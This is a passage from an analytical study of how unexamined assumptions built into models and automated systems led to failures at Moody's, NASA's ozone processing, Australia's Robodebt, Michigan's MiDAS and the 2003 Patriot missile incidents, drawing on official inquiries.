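They reconstructed this routine mainly from the reports of a Senate subcommittee and of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (FCIC), which interviewed 19 current or former Moody's employees. They also had more than 600 pages of the firm's memos, emails and other documents. Most witnesses testified under oath, but in 2010 they were explaining a failure everyone already knew about, so the emails are better evidence of what people thought at the time.

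The mortgage market had changed quickly. Subprime loans, which go to borrowers with weak credit histories, grew from a $70 billion market in 1996 to $520 billion in 2004. Before 2000, fewer than 2 per cent of mortgages required little or no documentation from the borrower. Between 2004 and 2007 more than 27 per cent did. Over the same years Moody's used three models:

| Model | Data behind it | How it estimated losses |
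|---|---|---|
| 1996 model | Mortgage pools from 1987 to 1992, plus industry data | It estimated how often each loan would default, and an analyst turned this into losses for the pool |
| M3 (2003) | More than 500,000 large loans to borrowers with good credit | It simulated each loan in 1,250 possible economies |
| M3 Subprime (2006) | About 2 million subprime loans over ten years | It used M3's simulated economies, with other settings that staff adjusted to match analysts' views |

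M3 covered better-quality loans. The FCIC found that Moody's kept using the 1996 model for subprime deals until the autumn of 2006, when house prices had already peaked.

Moody's began the downgrades in July 2007 with 399 subprime securities that banks had issued the year before. Three months later it downgraded another 2,506 tranches, worth $33.4 billion. By mid-2008, according to Omidvar and colleagues, it had downgraded 83 per cent of its AAA mortgage-backed tranches.

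### Dynamic inertia

Moody's introduced two new models in four years and updated its economic data every quarter, but Omidvar and colleagues still consider it inert. They call its condition dynamic inertia, in which an organisation keeps adjusting its algorithms to a changing environment but fails to adapt because it leaves the basic theory unchanged. They compare the process to a spring that stretches further and further until it snaps. In Argyris's terms, Moody's did a great deal of single-loop learning. Omidvar and colleagues attribute the inertia to four mechanisms.

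All three Moody's models projected future losses from past ones. House prices had fallen in individual states but not, in the data Moody's used, across the whole country, so the models gave little weight to a national fall. Jay Siegel, a former managing director who helped develop M3, said that analysts looked for a historical relationship and then decided whether it was robust enough to project forward. "It's almost like a legal precedent," he told investigators. Many of the changes Moody's made were meant to save time. One of its chief credit officers testified that years of success "may have induced managers to merely fine-tune the existing system".

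Moody's held on to its assumptions about the data as lenders and borrowers changed their behavior. In 2003 it wrote that better technology had lenders producing "pool after pool of loans with virtually identical aggregate risk characteristics". It kept trusting the loan tapes as lenders relaxed their standards, although a false income looks the same as a true one in a spreadsheet. Until 2007 it didn't think it needed the results of the banks' own checks on the loans. David Teicher of Moody's explained that "we believed in the accuracy of the information that we were getting". Moody's also continued to treat FICO scores, the standard American credit scores, as the main predictor of default, although borrowers had learned to raise their scores without becoming safer.

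The clearest evidence that nobody re-examined these assumptions comes from Jerome Fons, another former managing director. He sat on a senior credit committee, the natural place to discuss the falling quality of loans. Fons said that the committee "talked about everything but, you know, the elephant sitting on the table" and that loan quality never reached its agenda.

**Simulated economies.** M3 ran each loan through 1,250 possible futures, each with its own path for interest rates, unemployment and house prices. Roger Stein, who led the group that built M3 Subprime, explained that the first two periods of each path started from real data and that every later period started from the simulated results of the one before. A much simpler model, with invented numbers, gives an idea of how this works:

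*next quarter's growth* = 0.4 + 0.6 × *this quarter's growth* + *shock*

Growth here means the percentage change in house prices, and the shock is a random number that averages zero and has a standard deviation of 0.5. If prices are growing by 1 per cent a quarter, the model predicts the same growth next quarter, since 0.4 + 0.6 × 1 = 1. Total growth over three years averages about 12 per cent, with a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points. In the worst of 1,250 paths, prices typically end up roughly where they began. Siegel put the actual national fall at 38 per cent. Even a million paths of the toy model would almost certainly not include such a fall.

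Severe slumps are missing from the simulation because the average growth rate is positive and the shocks are small. A modeller who estimates both from decades without a national fall will get numbers like these. The FCIC found that house prices rose on average across Moody's scenarios, and that the firm never gave more weight to a decline even as prices reached unprecedented levels. Omidvar and colleagues say that the dependence of each period on the previous one kept outliers out, but this is probably wrong. In the toy model, that dependence makes long slumps more likely, because one bad quarter pulls down the next. Without it, the standard deviation over three years would be less than 2 points.

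**Divided responsibility.** Mathematicians built the simulation, mortgage analysts helped set the other parameters, and rating committees decided how closely to follow the result. Nobody was in charge of the whole process. Siegel said that few people understood how the model worked. In 2007 an employee complained by email that committee chairs were giving different guidance on how much extra protection would lift a bond to AAA, ranging from 10 per cent to a third of the bond's size. In such an arrangement, the mathematicians can assume that the mortgage analysts are watching the loans, while the analysts assume that the simulation accounts for the economy.

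### How far the Moody's case supports the theory

Moody's staff doubted their historical data more than the theory suggests. In an interview with FCIC staff, Stein said that a financial model could go without calibration only if its data were plentiful and covered several economic cycles, the model was complete and correct, and the world was not going to change. He said, "I don't think that we believed any of those three things to be true." His team found that the losses predicted from historical data were too low, so they raised them. For example, they assumed that fewer borrowers would repay early, which left more loans that could default. To set the AAA cushion, they took the losses in the worst of the 1,250 outcomes for a pool and more than doubled them.

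This re-examination led them to replace the historical record with the judgement of analysts and committees, who had not lived through a national collapse in house prices either. The change also made the process partly circular, because committees now consulted a model that staff had tuned to agree with committees. Stein raised a similar concern in a 2007 email, writing that the growing number of ad hoc rules was bringing them closer to "building models that ape analysts' expectations".

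Moody's said in its defence that it had responded to the market. In the *Testimony of Raymond W. McDaniel*, its chief executive told a Senate committee that the firm had steadily raised its loss expectations for subprime pools between 2003 and 2006. He said a AAA bond from 2006 would lose its first dollar only if more than half of the mortgages in the pool defaulted and recovered only half of the home's appraised value, which implies a cushion against losses of roughly a quarter of the pool. By early 2010, Moody's was projecting losses of 38 per cent on subprime loans from 2006, a figure that Peter Wallison, a member of the commission, cites in his *Dissenting Statement* on its report. Moody's had therefore adjusted in the right direction but not nearly far enough, which is consistent with dynamic inertia but also with a firm that found large adjustments expensive.

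### Fees as a rival explanation

The banks that wanted the ratings also paid for them, and they could take their business to a competitor. Moody's told the Securities and Exchange Commission in 2003 that this business model had intrinsic conflicts of interest. Revenue from rating mortgage securities and similar products then more than quadrupled before the crisis, according to the FCIC. A managing director wrote in 2007 that managers had to both win business and maintain the quality of ratings, and that the firm mostly left them to resolve the conflict.

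That remark appears in the Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts*, which accompanied a January 2017 settlement. Under the settlement, Moody's agreed to pay $863.79 million to the department, 21 states and Washington, DC, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *Moody's Settles Pre-Crisis Rating Charges for $864 Million* (2017). The statement describes two episodes that are hard to attribute to people no longer noticing their assumptions.

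From 2001, Moody's used a tool to set the cushions for tranches rated below AAA. A fixed rule in the tool made the cushion for a B2 rating, a low grade, equal to the loss that Moody's expected on the whole pool. Staff in the mortgage group knew that this was wrong. An internal memo in January 2007 said so, called the topic "pretty sensitive", and advised colleagues not to refer to the B2 cushion and the expected loss as the same thing. A few months earlier, managers had decided to look harder at how they rated these tranches, but their stated goal was to change the cushions as little as possible. In October 2007 a senior manager reported that a colleague, on a first pass, had found the ratings to be four notches off.

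The other episode concerns collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which are securities built out of other debts. In April 2004 a Moody's committee relaxed the limit on expected losses for some AAA tranches. The committee considered the published limit extremely conservative compared with the historical record, but it also called the limit "a serious business issue" in its minutes. The new limit was √(*ab*), the geometric mean of the AAA limit (*a*) and the limit for the next grade down (*b*). If *b* is ten times *a*, the new limit is about 3.2 times the published AAA limit. Moody's did not formally announce the change. It wrote the new limit into rating software that outsiders could use, but they could not readily have spotted it there.

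Someone who ran that software in 2006 relied on an assumption they didn't know about, but the people who had put it there remembered it. In 2007 Moody's analysts began adding an extra stress when rating CDOs made of other AAA CDOs, because they knew the first ratings had been lenient. These people saw the choice and kept quiet about it, so this was not normalisation.

Standard & Poor's also issued inaccurate ratings. The Senate subcommittee's report, *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, attributes both agencies' errors to the drive for market share, pressure from investment banks, inaccurate models and thin resources. The agencies used different methods; Moody's stated that its ratings reflected how much investors would lose as well as how likely a default was. Because both agencies failed on the same securities despite this difference, shared causes are more plausible than the details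 of either firm's models. Fees are one such cause, and another is the common belief that house prices wouldn't collapse, which people who earned nothing from ratings also held.

Omidvar and colleagues chose Moody's because it was an extreme case. They derived the four mechanisms from it, so the case can illustrate the theory but can't test it. A test would need a rating agency that used similar models but took no fees from banks, or one that took the same fees but didn't use models.

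### Hindsight, judgement and a misattributed figure

Wallison dismissed much of the commission's criticism of firms and rating analysts as "sheer hindsight". He pointed to two analysts at the investment bank Lehman Brothers who, in September 2007, tested a 30 per cent fall in house prices and concluded that the losses would be manageable. His objection has some force on house prices, since the only comparable fall was in the Great Depression.

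It is much weaker for the loan data. When Moody's made its first mass downgrade in July 2007, the loans were already failing even though national house prices had fallen only a little. The FCIC noted that Moody's did not sample or review individual loans. Some warnings also came from inside the firm. Stein wrote in a 2006 email that failing to recalibrate the prime model and fix the simulation would create a growing number of inconsistencies.

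More human judgement would not necessarily have helped. Committees could set protection above or below the model's figure, and Siegel described adding a point for lenders they considered weak. But in 2007 a Moody's employee acknowledged to Citigroup that the committee had agreed on less protection for a deal than the M3 Subprime model had indicated. Moody's downgraded many of Citigroup's tranches within a year.

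For subprime deals, it is also unclear how much of the failure to attribute to automation. Until the end of 2006, committees relied mainly on comparing each deal with earlier ones. The FCIC followed one Citigroup deal made up of loans from the subprime lender New Century. Moody's ran its model on the pool, but the lead analyst also noted that the deal resembled an earlier one and recommended the same level of protection. The firm then made some adjustments to that level for riskier loans. A committee can rely on precedents like this without any software, and the precedents will mislead it in the same way once the loans get worse.

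Omidvar and colleagues misattribute one figure to the commission. They write that counting about 12 million mortgages as subprime rather than prime would have raised the predicted delinquency rate by 86 per cent, and they cite page 468 of the commission's report. That page is in Wallison's dissent, and the figure comes from his own appendix. It describes the whole American mortgage market and is not an output of any Moody's model.

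The data behind the figure are also disputed. Wallison relied on counts by Edward Pinto, his colleague at the American Enterprise Institute. The commission's chairman, Phil Angelides, said that its report had "analyzed and debunked" them, as quoted by the Center for American Progress, a think tank that opposes Wallison's view. Some of what Wallison describes comes from public filings. Fannie Mae, the government-sponsored mortgage company, classed a loan as subprime based on whether it came from a specialist subprime lender or a subprime division of a large lender, regardless of the borrower's credit. This rule is an example of an assumption encoded in somebody else's data. The Moody's case doesn't depend on the 86 per cent figure, which is best left out.

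### The ozone hole and the software that flagged it

In May 1985 Joe Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that the ozone layer above their station at Halley Bay was thinning drastically every spring. A NASA satellite had been measuring ozone worldwide since 1978. According to the popular story, NASA missed the hole because its software threw out the low readings as errors, and scientists noticed the readings only when they rechecked the data after the British paper.

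Friedrich Pukelsheim, a statistician, had heard a version of the story in which modern statistical methods were at fault. He tried to trace it and found colleagues who knew the story but could not supply any facts. He then published a reply from Richard McPeters, the head of NASA's ozone processing team, in *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (IMS Bulletin, 1990). McPeters blamed the story on a colleague who had not been directly involved in the processing and had given a wrong answer on a television programme.

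The fullest account of the software is *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (2018) by Bhartia and McPeters, who both worked on the NASA data. The satellite measured ultraviolet sunlight scattered back from the atmosphere, and software converted the measurements into amounts of ozone. This calculation is unstable unless the software starts with an assumption about how ozone is distributed by height. The team supplied 21 standard profiles, based on earlier measurements, with totals from 200 to 650 Dobson units. (A hundred Dobson units equal a layer of pure ozone one millimetre thick at standard temperature and pressure.) The software could not reliably process values far outside that range, so it flagged them.

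Nobody expected such values, because scientists thought that chlorofluorocarbons, the industrial gases then under suspicion, would reduce total ozone by about 1 per cent a decade, and that the first signs would appear about 40 kilometres up. The range of profiles encoded this assumption, which failed over Antarctica in October 1983.

NASA was about nine months behind in processing its data and did not reach that month until June 1984. Bhartia and McPeters say that staff noticed the problem within hours and analysed it within days. They first suspected the satellite, which had long outlived its design life of one year, but soon ruled that out. Then they compared its readings with those from the ground station at the South Pole, a trusted source. The satellite showed fewer than 180 units, while the station had reported normal values of about 300. The station was wrong because its operators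 had measured at the wrong wavelengths. In October 1984 NASA received new data from the station that confirmed the satellite's readings, and in December the team submitted an abstract to a conference.

As a temporary fix, the programmers extended the profiles linearly to lower ozone values. For example, the 150-unit profile would be the 200-unit profile minus the difference between the 250-unit and 200-unit profiles. The shape turned out to be wrong in the lower stratosphere, but the resulting maps were close to later, corrected ones.

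Other accounts differ on several details. Gavin Schmidt (2017), in *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?*, reviewed the record after repeating the popular story for years. A reader's comment under his article quotes a much less flattering version that Farman gave in an oral history interview. *Discovering the ozone hole* (Kleespies, 2015), a letter to a physics magazine, describes an earlier episode from Kleespies's first job, as a programmer with a NASA contractor.

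| Account | Lower limit, in Dobson units | When the flags appeared | Whether anyone looked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhartia and McPeters | Profiles began at 200; software flagged values far below | June 1984 | Yes, within hours |
| McPeters in the IMS Bulletin | 180 | July 1984 | Yes, because the number of flags suddenly rose |
| Schmidt | 180 | August 1984 or soon after | Yes |
| Farman's interview | Not given | Before the British paper; NASA knew by about January 1985 | Not at first; about 70 per cent of the October data had flags and nobody was told |
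| Kleespies | About 200, from memory | Winter 1978, in data from 1970–71 | Yes, for most of an hour, without a conclusion |

The thresholds are easy to reconcile, since 180 is a reasonable cut-off for profiles that start at 200. The dates for 1984 differ by a couple of months at most. The accounts disagree mainly about whether anyone looked at the flagged values. Only the NASA team's recollections support "within hours", but the December 1984 abstract shows that the team had found the low values and taken them seriously about five months before the British paper appeared. Even Farman thought that NASA knew before publication. So the popular story is wrong about the main point, although Farman's complaint that the flags sat unread for a time could still be partly right.

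The 1978 episode is more awkward for NASA. Kleespies's job was to plot where the software failed on data from an earlier satellite. One type of failure, ozone below the lower limit, occurred mainly over Antarctica. His presentation stopped while the senior scientists debated what this meant, and then the meeting moved on. He now considers the plot an early sign of ozone destruction. That is doubtful, because readings at Halley Bay did not fall below 200 until 1983, and Bhartia and McPeters say nobody could tell at the time whether the old satellite's occasional very low values were real.

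Earlier low readings, whatever explained them, seem to have affected what people found surprising later. In October 1983 Shanklin wrote to a NASA centre in Virginia, reporting ozone values of around 200 units and asking whether the satellite confirmed them. His letter reached a group that worked with balloons and apparently never got to the satellite team in Maryland, which had not yet processed the data anyway. But Bhartia and McPeters add that values of 200 would not have been surprising, because satellites had recorded them over Antarctica since 1970. Scientists had discussed the anomaly, left it unexplained and grown used to it, rather as happened with the first eroded O-rings on the space shuttle.

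### Visible rejections and someone to look at them

The ozone case allows a rough version of the comparison the theories call for, between a largely manual operation and an automated one facing the same change. The British measured the low ozone of October 1983 from the ground and published in May 1985, 19 months later. NASA measured it from orbit and submitted its abstract after 14 months, about eight of which were due to a processing backlog. Publication is a later stage than submitting an abstract, so the difference means little. Still, there is no sign that automation made NASA slower to question its assumption. Both groups spent months checking whether their instruments were at fault.

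The worst error was in the South Pole readings, which people took by hand. These readings were wrong by a factor of about two but looked normal, so people did not scrutinize them as they did the satellite's correct readings. Checking data against a trusted source gives people false confidence when they examine only the more surprising of two conflicting readings.

Moody's and NASA both built assumptions based on past data into their software, but they handled cases that didn't fit differently. NASA's software kept each suspect value and flagged it. Among 50 million measurements a year, a few suspect values were insignificant, but a sudden rise in flags showed up in the quality checks, and one team was responsible for investigating it. At Moody's, a loan with an invented income fell within the normal range, so the model processed it like any other, and rejections didn't increase as lending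 standards fell. Defaults eventually signaled a problem, but by then investors owned the securities. Several groups could have asked about the quality of the loans, but none was clearly responsible for doing so.

The cases also differed because no client was paying NASA for high ozone readings and threatening to take its business elsewhere. Visible rejections and clear responsibility were not enough in 1978, when the flags were on the screen and the people responsible were in the room. Those scientists had only a plot of seven-year-old data and, as far as Kleespies recalls, nothing to compare it with. In 1984 the team could see a sudden change from earlier years and wait for another set of ground measurements.

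Moody's could have obtained the equivalent of ground measurements by pulling a few hundred loan files from each large lender and phoning the borrowers' employers. The invented bank with the payslip rule could do something similar if it made someone responsible for counting refusals by occupation, perhaps during periodic validation of the model, and for finding out what a sample of the refused applicants actually earned.

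## Official inquiries into automated decisions that went wrong

The invented bank's payslip rule has a real counterpart in Australia, where the government ran an automated system between 2015 and 2019 that treated people on benefits as if they earned the same amount every fortnight. It wrongly demanded money from hundreds of thousands of them. Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan spread claimants' wages evenly over 13 weeks and accused tens of thousands of people of fraud. Official bodies later investigated both systems. They had also investigated the US Army's Patriot missile system after it shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003.

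### Robodebt and income averaging

Australian income support depends on what a person earns each fortnight, so someone without work this fortnight can get help whatever they earned earlier in the year. Employers reported pay to the tax office only as a total for a longer period, often the whole financial year. Under the scheme popularly known as Robodebt, the Department of Human Services compared the tax office's records with its own. If they didn't match and the recipient gave no accepted explanation, the software divided the employer's total evenly among the fortnights and recalculated the benefit.

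Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 over 13 fortnights of work and claims benefits for the other 13, when she earns nothing. In this simplified example, the full benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100 in that fortnight.

| Per fortnight | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights out of work |
|---|---|---|
| What she earned | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| What averaging assigns to her | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
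| Benefit she received | None claimed | A$500 |
| Benefit due on the averaged income | None claimed | A$50 |
| Apparent overpayment | None | A$450 |

The scheme calculates thirteen overpayments of A$450, for a debt of A$5,850. Its 10 per cent penalty raises this to A$6,435, although she reported her income correctly and owes nothing.

Income averaging does much less harm to people with steadier work. For someone on benefits all year who earned A$300 one fortnight and A$700 the next, it would give the right total, because the errors in the two fortnights cancel out. It fails worst for people who move in and out of work, and the government had spent decades encouraging people on benefits to take irregular work. In The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, Peter Whiteford points out that Australia has amended its social security law more than 20 times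 since 1980 to encourage part-time and casual jobs.

For years before Robodebt, the department had compared its records with tax data, but a mismatch was only a reason to look at the file. The overview by the Royal Commission into the scheme, reproduced in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), describes the old procedure. Compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the strongest signs of overpayment. An officer read the file, contacted the recipient and, if that didn't settle the matter, required the employer to supply detailed pay records. Officers did sometimes average a person's income, often after the person had agreed that the result was about right.

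Robodebt removed the officer from most cases and left recipients to disprove the averaged figure, sometimes with payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep them for six months. Staff left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online. From September 2016 the department sent out 20,000 letters a week, about the number of files officers used to review in a year. By late January 2017, 76 per cent of the people who had gone through the online system had debts based on averaging, a total of 99,404 recipients.

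Officers had used phone calls to find out whether a person's income was steady. But keeping people in the process did not guarantee that anyone would ask. In 2015 the department ran a pilot and a manual version of the scheme, in which staff handled the cases but still relied on the tax data when a recipient didn't reply. So the rule could do harm without the software, although far more slowly.

The savings estimate also assumed that much money remained to be recovered. The department had found 866,857 mismatches over three financial years and expected to save A$1.1 billion by reviewing them. But a mismatch is not necessarily an overpayment, and officers had already reviewed the roughly 20,000 most promising files from each year. The commission thought those files had probably yielded most of the recoverable money.

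### Officials who knew about the legal doubt

In late 2014 lawyers inside the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, warned that averaging might be inconsistent with the law, and a policy adviser added that the resulting debts might be wrong. In February 2015 two ministers received a briefing that the scheme would need new legislation. By 3 March the proposal for Cabinet stated that the scheme needed no new legislation. The proposal didn't mention averaging, and it falsely claimed that the method of assessing income would stay the same. The commission found it "not credible" that anyone closely involved believed the plan had fundamentally changed.

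The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) later examined six people whom the Royal Commission had referred to it. It found that a general manager at Human Services had intentionally misled Social Services staff in 2015, while they were preparing the Cabinet submission, and that another official had intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, in 2017. It concluded that the other four had not engaged in corrupt conduct as the law defines it. The Anti-Corruption Commission made these findings on the balance of probabilities and did not have enough admissible evidence to refer either official for prosecution.

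The Ombudsman was the outside reviewer best placed to challenge the assumption that income averaging was lawful. He asked Social Services for its legal advice and received an unconvincing account of why the 2014 warning no longer applied. In April 2017 he reported many technical problems but was satisfied that the system raised accurate debts "based on the available information". He did not address whether averaging had any legal authority. According to *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, ministers and officials then cited his report to journalists, academics and a Senate committee as proof that the scheme was lawful. This made the assumption harder for others to question.

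Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, where people could contest their debts, set aside a number of them because an average cannot prove what someone earned in a particular fortnight. Human Services looked for other evidence in those cases but went on averaging in the rest, which was easier because the tribunal did not publish the decisions. Argyris would have recognised this as single-loop learning, but here the department's staff had the objection in writing. In August 2018 a law firm's draft advice also concluded that averaging was not permissible, but nobody had the draft finalised or acted on it.

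Newspapers and social media were full of examples of demonstrably wrong debts by December 2016, three months after the full launch, and the national body for welfare charities wrote to the minister that month to explain what averaging did. Ending the practice took nearly three more years and two court cases. The Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that averaged tax data alone could not establish a debt, and in November the government announced that it would stop raising debts on that basis.

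The government later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts. It settled a class action in 2020, but SBS News reported that about 45 per cent of those compensated received less than A$100. In September 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million.

Robodebt's use of averaging is mainly a case of people noticing a problem and carrying on. The 10 per cent penalty is a better example of an assumption nobody examined. To charge it lawfully, the department had to show that a recipient had failed to report a change in income, and the commission found no evidence that anyone had considered the grounds for charging it. Internal lawyers later seem to have assumed that if averaging produced a debt, the person must have misreported. The commission wrote that the need for compelling evidence "seems not to have crossed anyone's mind". Even this isn't quite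 normalisation, which would require people to have questioned the penalty's basis at first and gradually stopped.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended attaching legal advice to Cabinet proposals, which would make a known problem harder to hide. Other recommendations would help people notice a problem in the first place: departments should document the basis for the assumptions in their savings estimates, consult frontline staff when designing programmes, and have senior managers spend time serving the public.

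### MiDAS and the finding of fraud

Michigan's unemployment agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class* describes how it worked. The software compared the benefits a person had received with the wages an employer reported for each quarter. If the employer did not break the wages down by week, the software divided them by 13. A man who earned $5,200 in four weeks and then lost his job would appear to have earned $400 a week all quarter, including the nine weeks when he was claiming benefits.

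Robodebt's software made a similar error, but MiDAS also decided what the claimant had intended. Fraud under Michigan law requires an intentional misrepresentation, which the software could not detect. It sent claimants a questionnaire and treated them as guilty if they did not answer within 10 days online or 14 days by post. Claimants who answered could tick "I needed the money" as their reason for thinking they were entitled to benefits, and the software counted that as fraud even if they had just denied giving false information on purpose. Because it went back six years, it also sent questionnaires to people who had long since moved house or stopped checking their accounts. The penalty was up to four times the overpayment.

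Agency staff had previously judged whether a claimant meant to deceive. A contractor on the project, CSG Government Solutions, recommended automation partly to reverse a culture in which "staff is reluctant to render a determination of fraud". This fits the view of the designer Bainbridge describes, who regards operators as a source of error. Some of the reluctance may have been timidity, but some was probably ordinary doubt among people who had talked to claimants and knew how confusing the forms were.

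Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who headed the policy unit, testified that he had recommended against the decision trees for fraud and that his advice "went unheeded", according to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*. The court could not tell whether he had advised the agency's director, her predecessor or both. He had not reviewed whether spreading wages was lawful, even though his unit made the major policy decisions about MiDAS. The director said she had been unaware of any problems beyond the occasional hiccup, and that the system "did what we thought it was to do".

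The agency's own totals contained a warning. In 2014 it recorded more than 26,000 cases of fraud, over five times the yearly average, according to Michigan Public (2015). Steve Gray, who represented claimants, noticed the rise at about the time the new system arrived. NASA's ozone team had treated a sudden increase in flagged readings as a possible sign of a faulty instrument, but an agency that has just bought a fraud detector can easily take a sudden increase in fraud as evidence that the detector works. It may also welcome the extra revenue. MIRS News Service's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017) cites a legislative estimate that the agency's fund for penalties and interest grew from $3.1 million to $102.5 million in four years.

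Claimants sued in April 2015. In August the director switched off the automatic fraud decisions after staff told her that the system was finding fraud too often. In September the US Department of Labor wrote to her that an automated system was not allowed to make such decisions, and she replied that her staff could find no such limit in the regulations. *Mich. Staffers Not Liable For Unemployment Fraud Error* (Ferguson, 2023) reports that in 2023 a divided appeals court sharply criticised the system but held that the agency's leaders should not have to face a jury.

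### Comparing MiDAS's error rates

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency eventually reviewed every unappealed fraud penalty from the period. Its *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results for the two groups, and MIRS News Service gives the overall number of reversals.

| How the agency had reached its finding | Cases reviewed | Findings reversed |
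|---|---|---|
| By computer | 40,195 | 85% |
| By computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| All cases | 62,784 | 70% |

Press reports often give an error rate of 93 per cent. That figure comes from an earlier review of only some of the cases (Michigan Public, *State review*, 2016).

The error rate was about half as high when a person was involved, but the agency didn't assign cases to investigators at random, so the difference may have other causes. The reviewers also overturned every finding that rested on a claimant's failure to reply, and the Department of Labor had found that most of the fraud cases it examined were automatic decisions of that type. Much of the 85 per cent may therefore reflect this blanket rule, which is sensible but reveals little about what each claimant did. According to the agency, most people whose findings it reversed had received money they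 were not entitled to, but without intending fraud.

The boundary between the groups is also unclear. Staff who decided cases could use the same decision trees as the software, so "human involvement" might mean a person clicking through the steps the computer would have followed. The agency once estimated that only 14.8 per cent of its fraud findings potentially came from what the claimants' lawyers called auto-adjudication, whereas computer decisions make up 64 per cent of the cases in the table. The two figures must be based on different definitions.

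The reversals among cases with staff involvement are more informative than the gap between the groups. By May 2017 the agency had reviewed about half of those cases. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that the agency had reversed 6,872 of the 14,454 it had reviewed, and that 72 per cent of the reversals were due to the averaging of wages over a quarter. Averaging therefore led to the reversal of about a third of all the staff-involved findings reviewed. Staff had handled these findings without correcting the software's assumption that wages were spread evenly over the quarter. The agency reversed such findings whenever the employer didn't provide weekly figures, so some of the claimants may still have been working while they claimed. But the staff had no weekly figures either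 when they accepted the findings of fraud.

### The Patriot incidents of 2003

Patriot crews in the Iraq war had about a minute to check a doubtful target, whereas a benefits agency can take a week to check a doubtful case. Patriot is a ground-based system that tracks missiles and aircraft by radar and fires missiles at them. Its task in the war was to stop Iraqi ballistic missiles, but a battery could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signals.

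On the night of 22 March 2003, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to base, killing its pilot and navigator. Less than two weeks later, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F-18 and killed its pilot. In a third incident, the pilot of an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery that he mistook for an enemy one.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British Board of Inquiry's findings on the Tornado. Patriot's computer classified an object as an anti-radiation missile from its flight profile and other characteristics, including whether it answered an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) signal. The criteria were very broad because they were based on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The Tornado met these criteria as it began its descent. It didn't answer the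 signal, most likely because its IFF equipment had lost power, a fault the cockpit might not display. The Patriot crew saw the symbol for a missile heading straight at them and fired.

The board concluded that the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. The people who could have narrowed them had time to do so before the war, unlike the soldiers at the screen, who were also unusually isolated that night. Their battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. They also lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used.

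The criteria also relied on friendly aircraft answering the signal, which people had seen fail many times. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, reported that the encrypted mode had performed very poorly in Iraq, as it had in many training exercises. Its task force was puzzled that the problem "never garners enough resolve and support" for a lasting fix. This resembles the shuttle's O-rings, a known fault that recurred without disaster until people were used to it. But the board's public summary doesn't record how officials justified the delay, so they may have been alarmed all along and short of money.

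Army instructors had taught Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The British board considered this crew fully trained, but found that the training had focused on recognising generic threats and had covered little about Iraq's weapons or false alarms. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command found the crew had followed existing procedures. The decision to fire was formally theirs, but they had been given very little that would help them reach a different decision from the computer's. Automation bias is a poor description of what happened, because they had hardly any contrary evidence to disregard.

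The Defense Science Board criticised how the whole Patriot system operated. Its largely automatic mode suited a heavy missile attack, in which people would be too slow. But in 30 days of war in Iraq, Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. With so many friendly flights, even a very accurate classifier becomes dangerous. If it mistook one sortie in 5,000 for a missile, it would produce about eight false targets, nearly as many as the real ones. In a war with 900 incoming missiles, eight false targets would be less than 1 per cent of the total. The assumption that most tracks that look threatening are real threats had been built into both the software and the training, and it was false in Iraq because friendly flights so heavily outnumbered missiles.

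John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, studied Patriot crews for decades. Hawley (2017) argues in *Patriot Wars* that people are bad at monitoring an automated system for long periods and then stepping in at short notice. He also argues that the Army relied too heavily on routine drills, which don't build the expertise crews need to overrule the machine. This is close to Bainbridge's argument that automation raises the skill an operator needs. CNAS (2017), the think tank that published his report, attributes the two shootdowns to a complex mix of human and machine failures.

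The Patriot case involved both an untested assumption and weak operator skill. The crew had not learned to recognise false alarms because their training had not focused on it, and there is no evidence that anyone had lost a skill. Practice at the old manual task would therefore not obviously have helped.

A crew that pauses to question each track will spare some aircraft, but it might also let a missile through if attacks are heavier than those Patriot faced. Patriot engaged all nine of the ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, with eight confirmed successes and one probable success, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. The task force still recommended giving operators more oversight and control, which would require new software, displays and training.

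### Limits of inquiries as evidence

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme heard 115 witnesses and obtained more than 958,000 documents from the government. But even a thorough inquiry begins only after a failure, so it can't show how many agencies noticed a similar error in time.

Inquiries also look for everything that contributed to a failure, and they seldom estimate how much each factor mattered. The British board named eight contributory factors in the loss of the Tornado, from the classification criteria to the route the aircraft flew. A working IFF set alone would have prevented the shootdown, and correcting any one of several other factors probably would have too. The board's method could not isolate the effect of automation. A comparison with manual work would help, but neither state nor federal investigators measured how often Michigan's staff wrongly found fraud before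 MiDAS, or how often Australian officers raised wrong debts before Robodebt.

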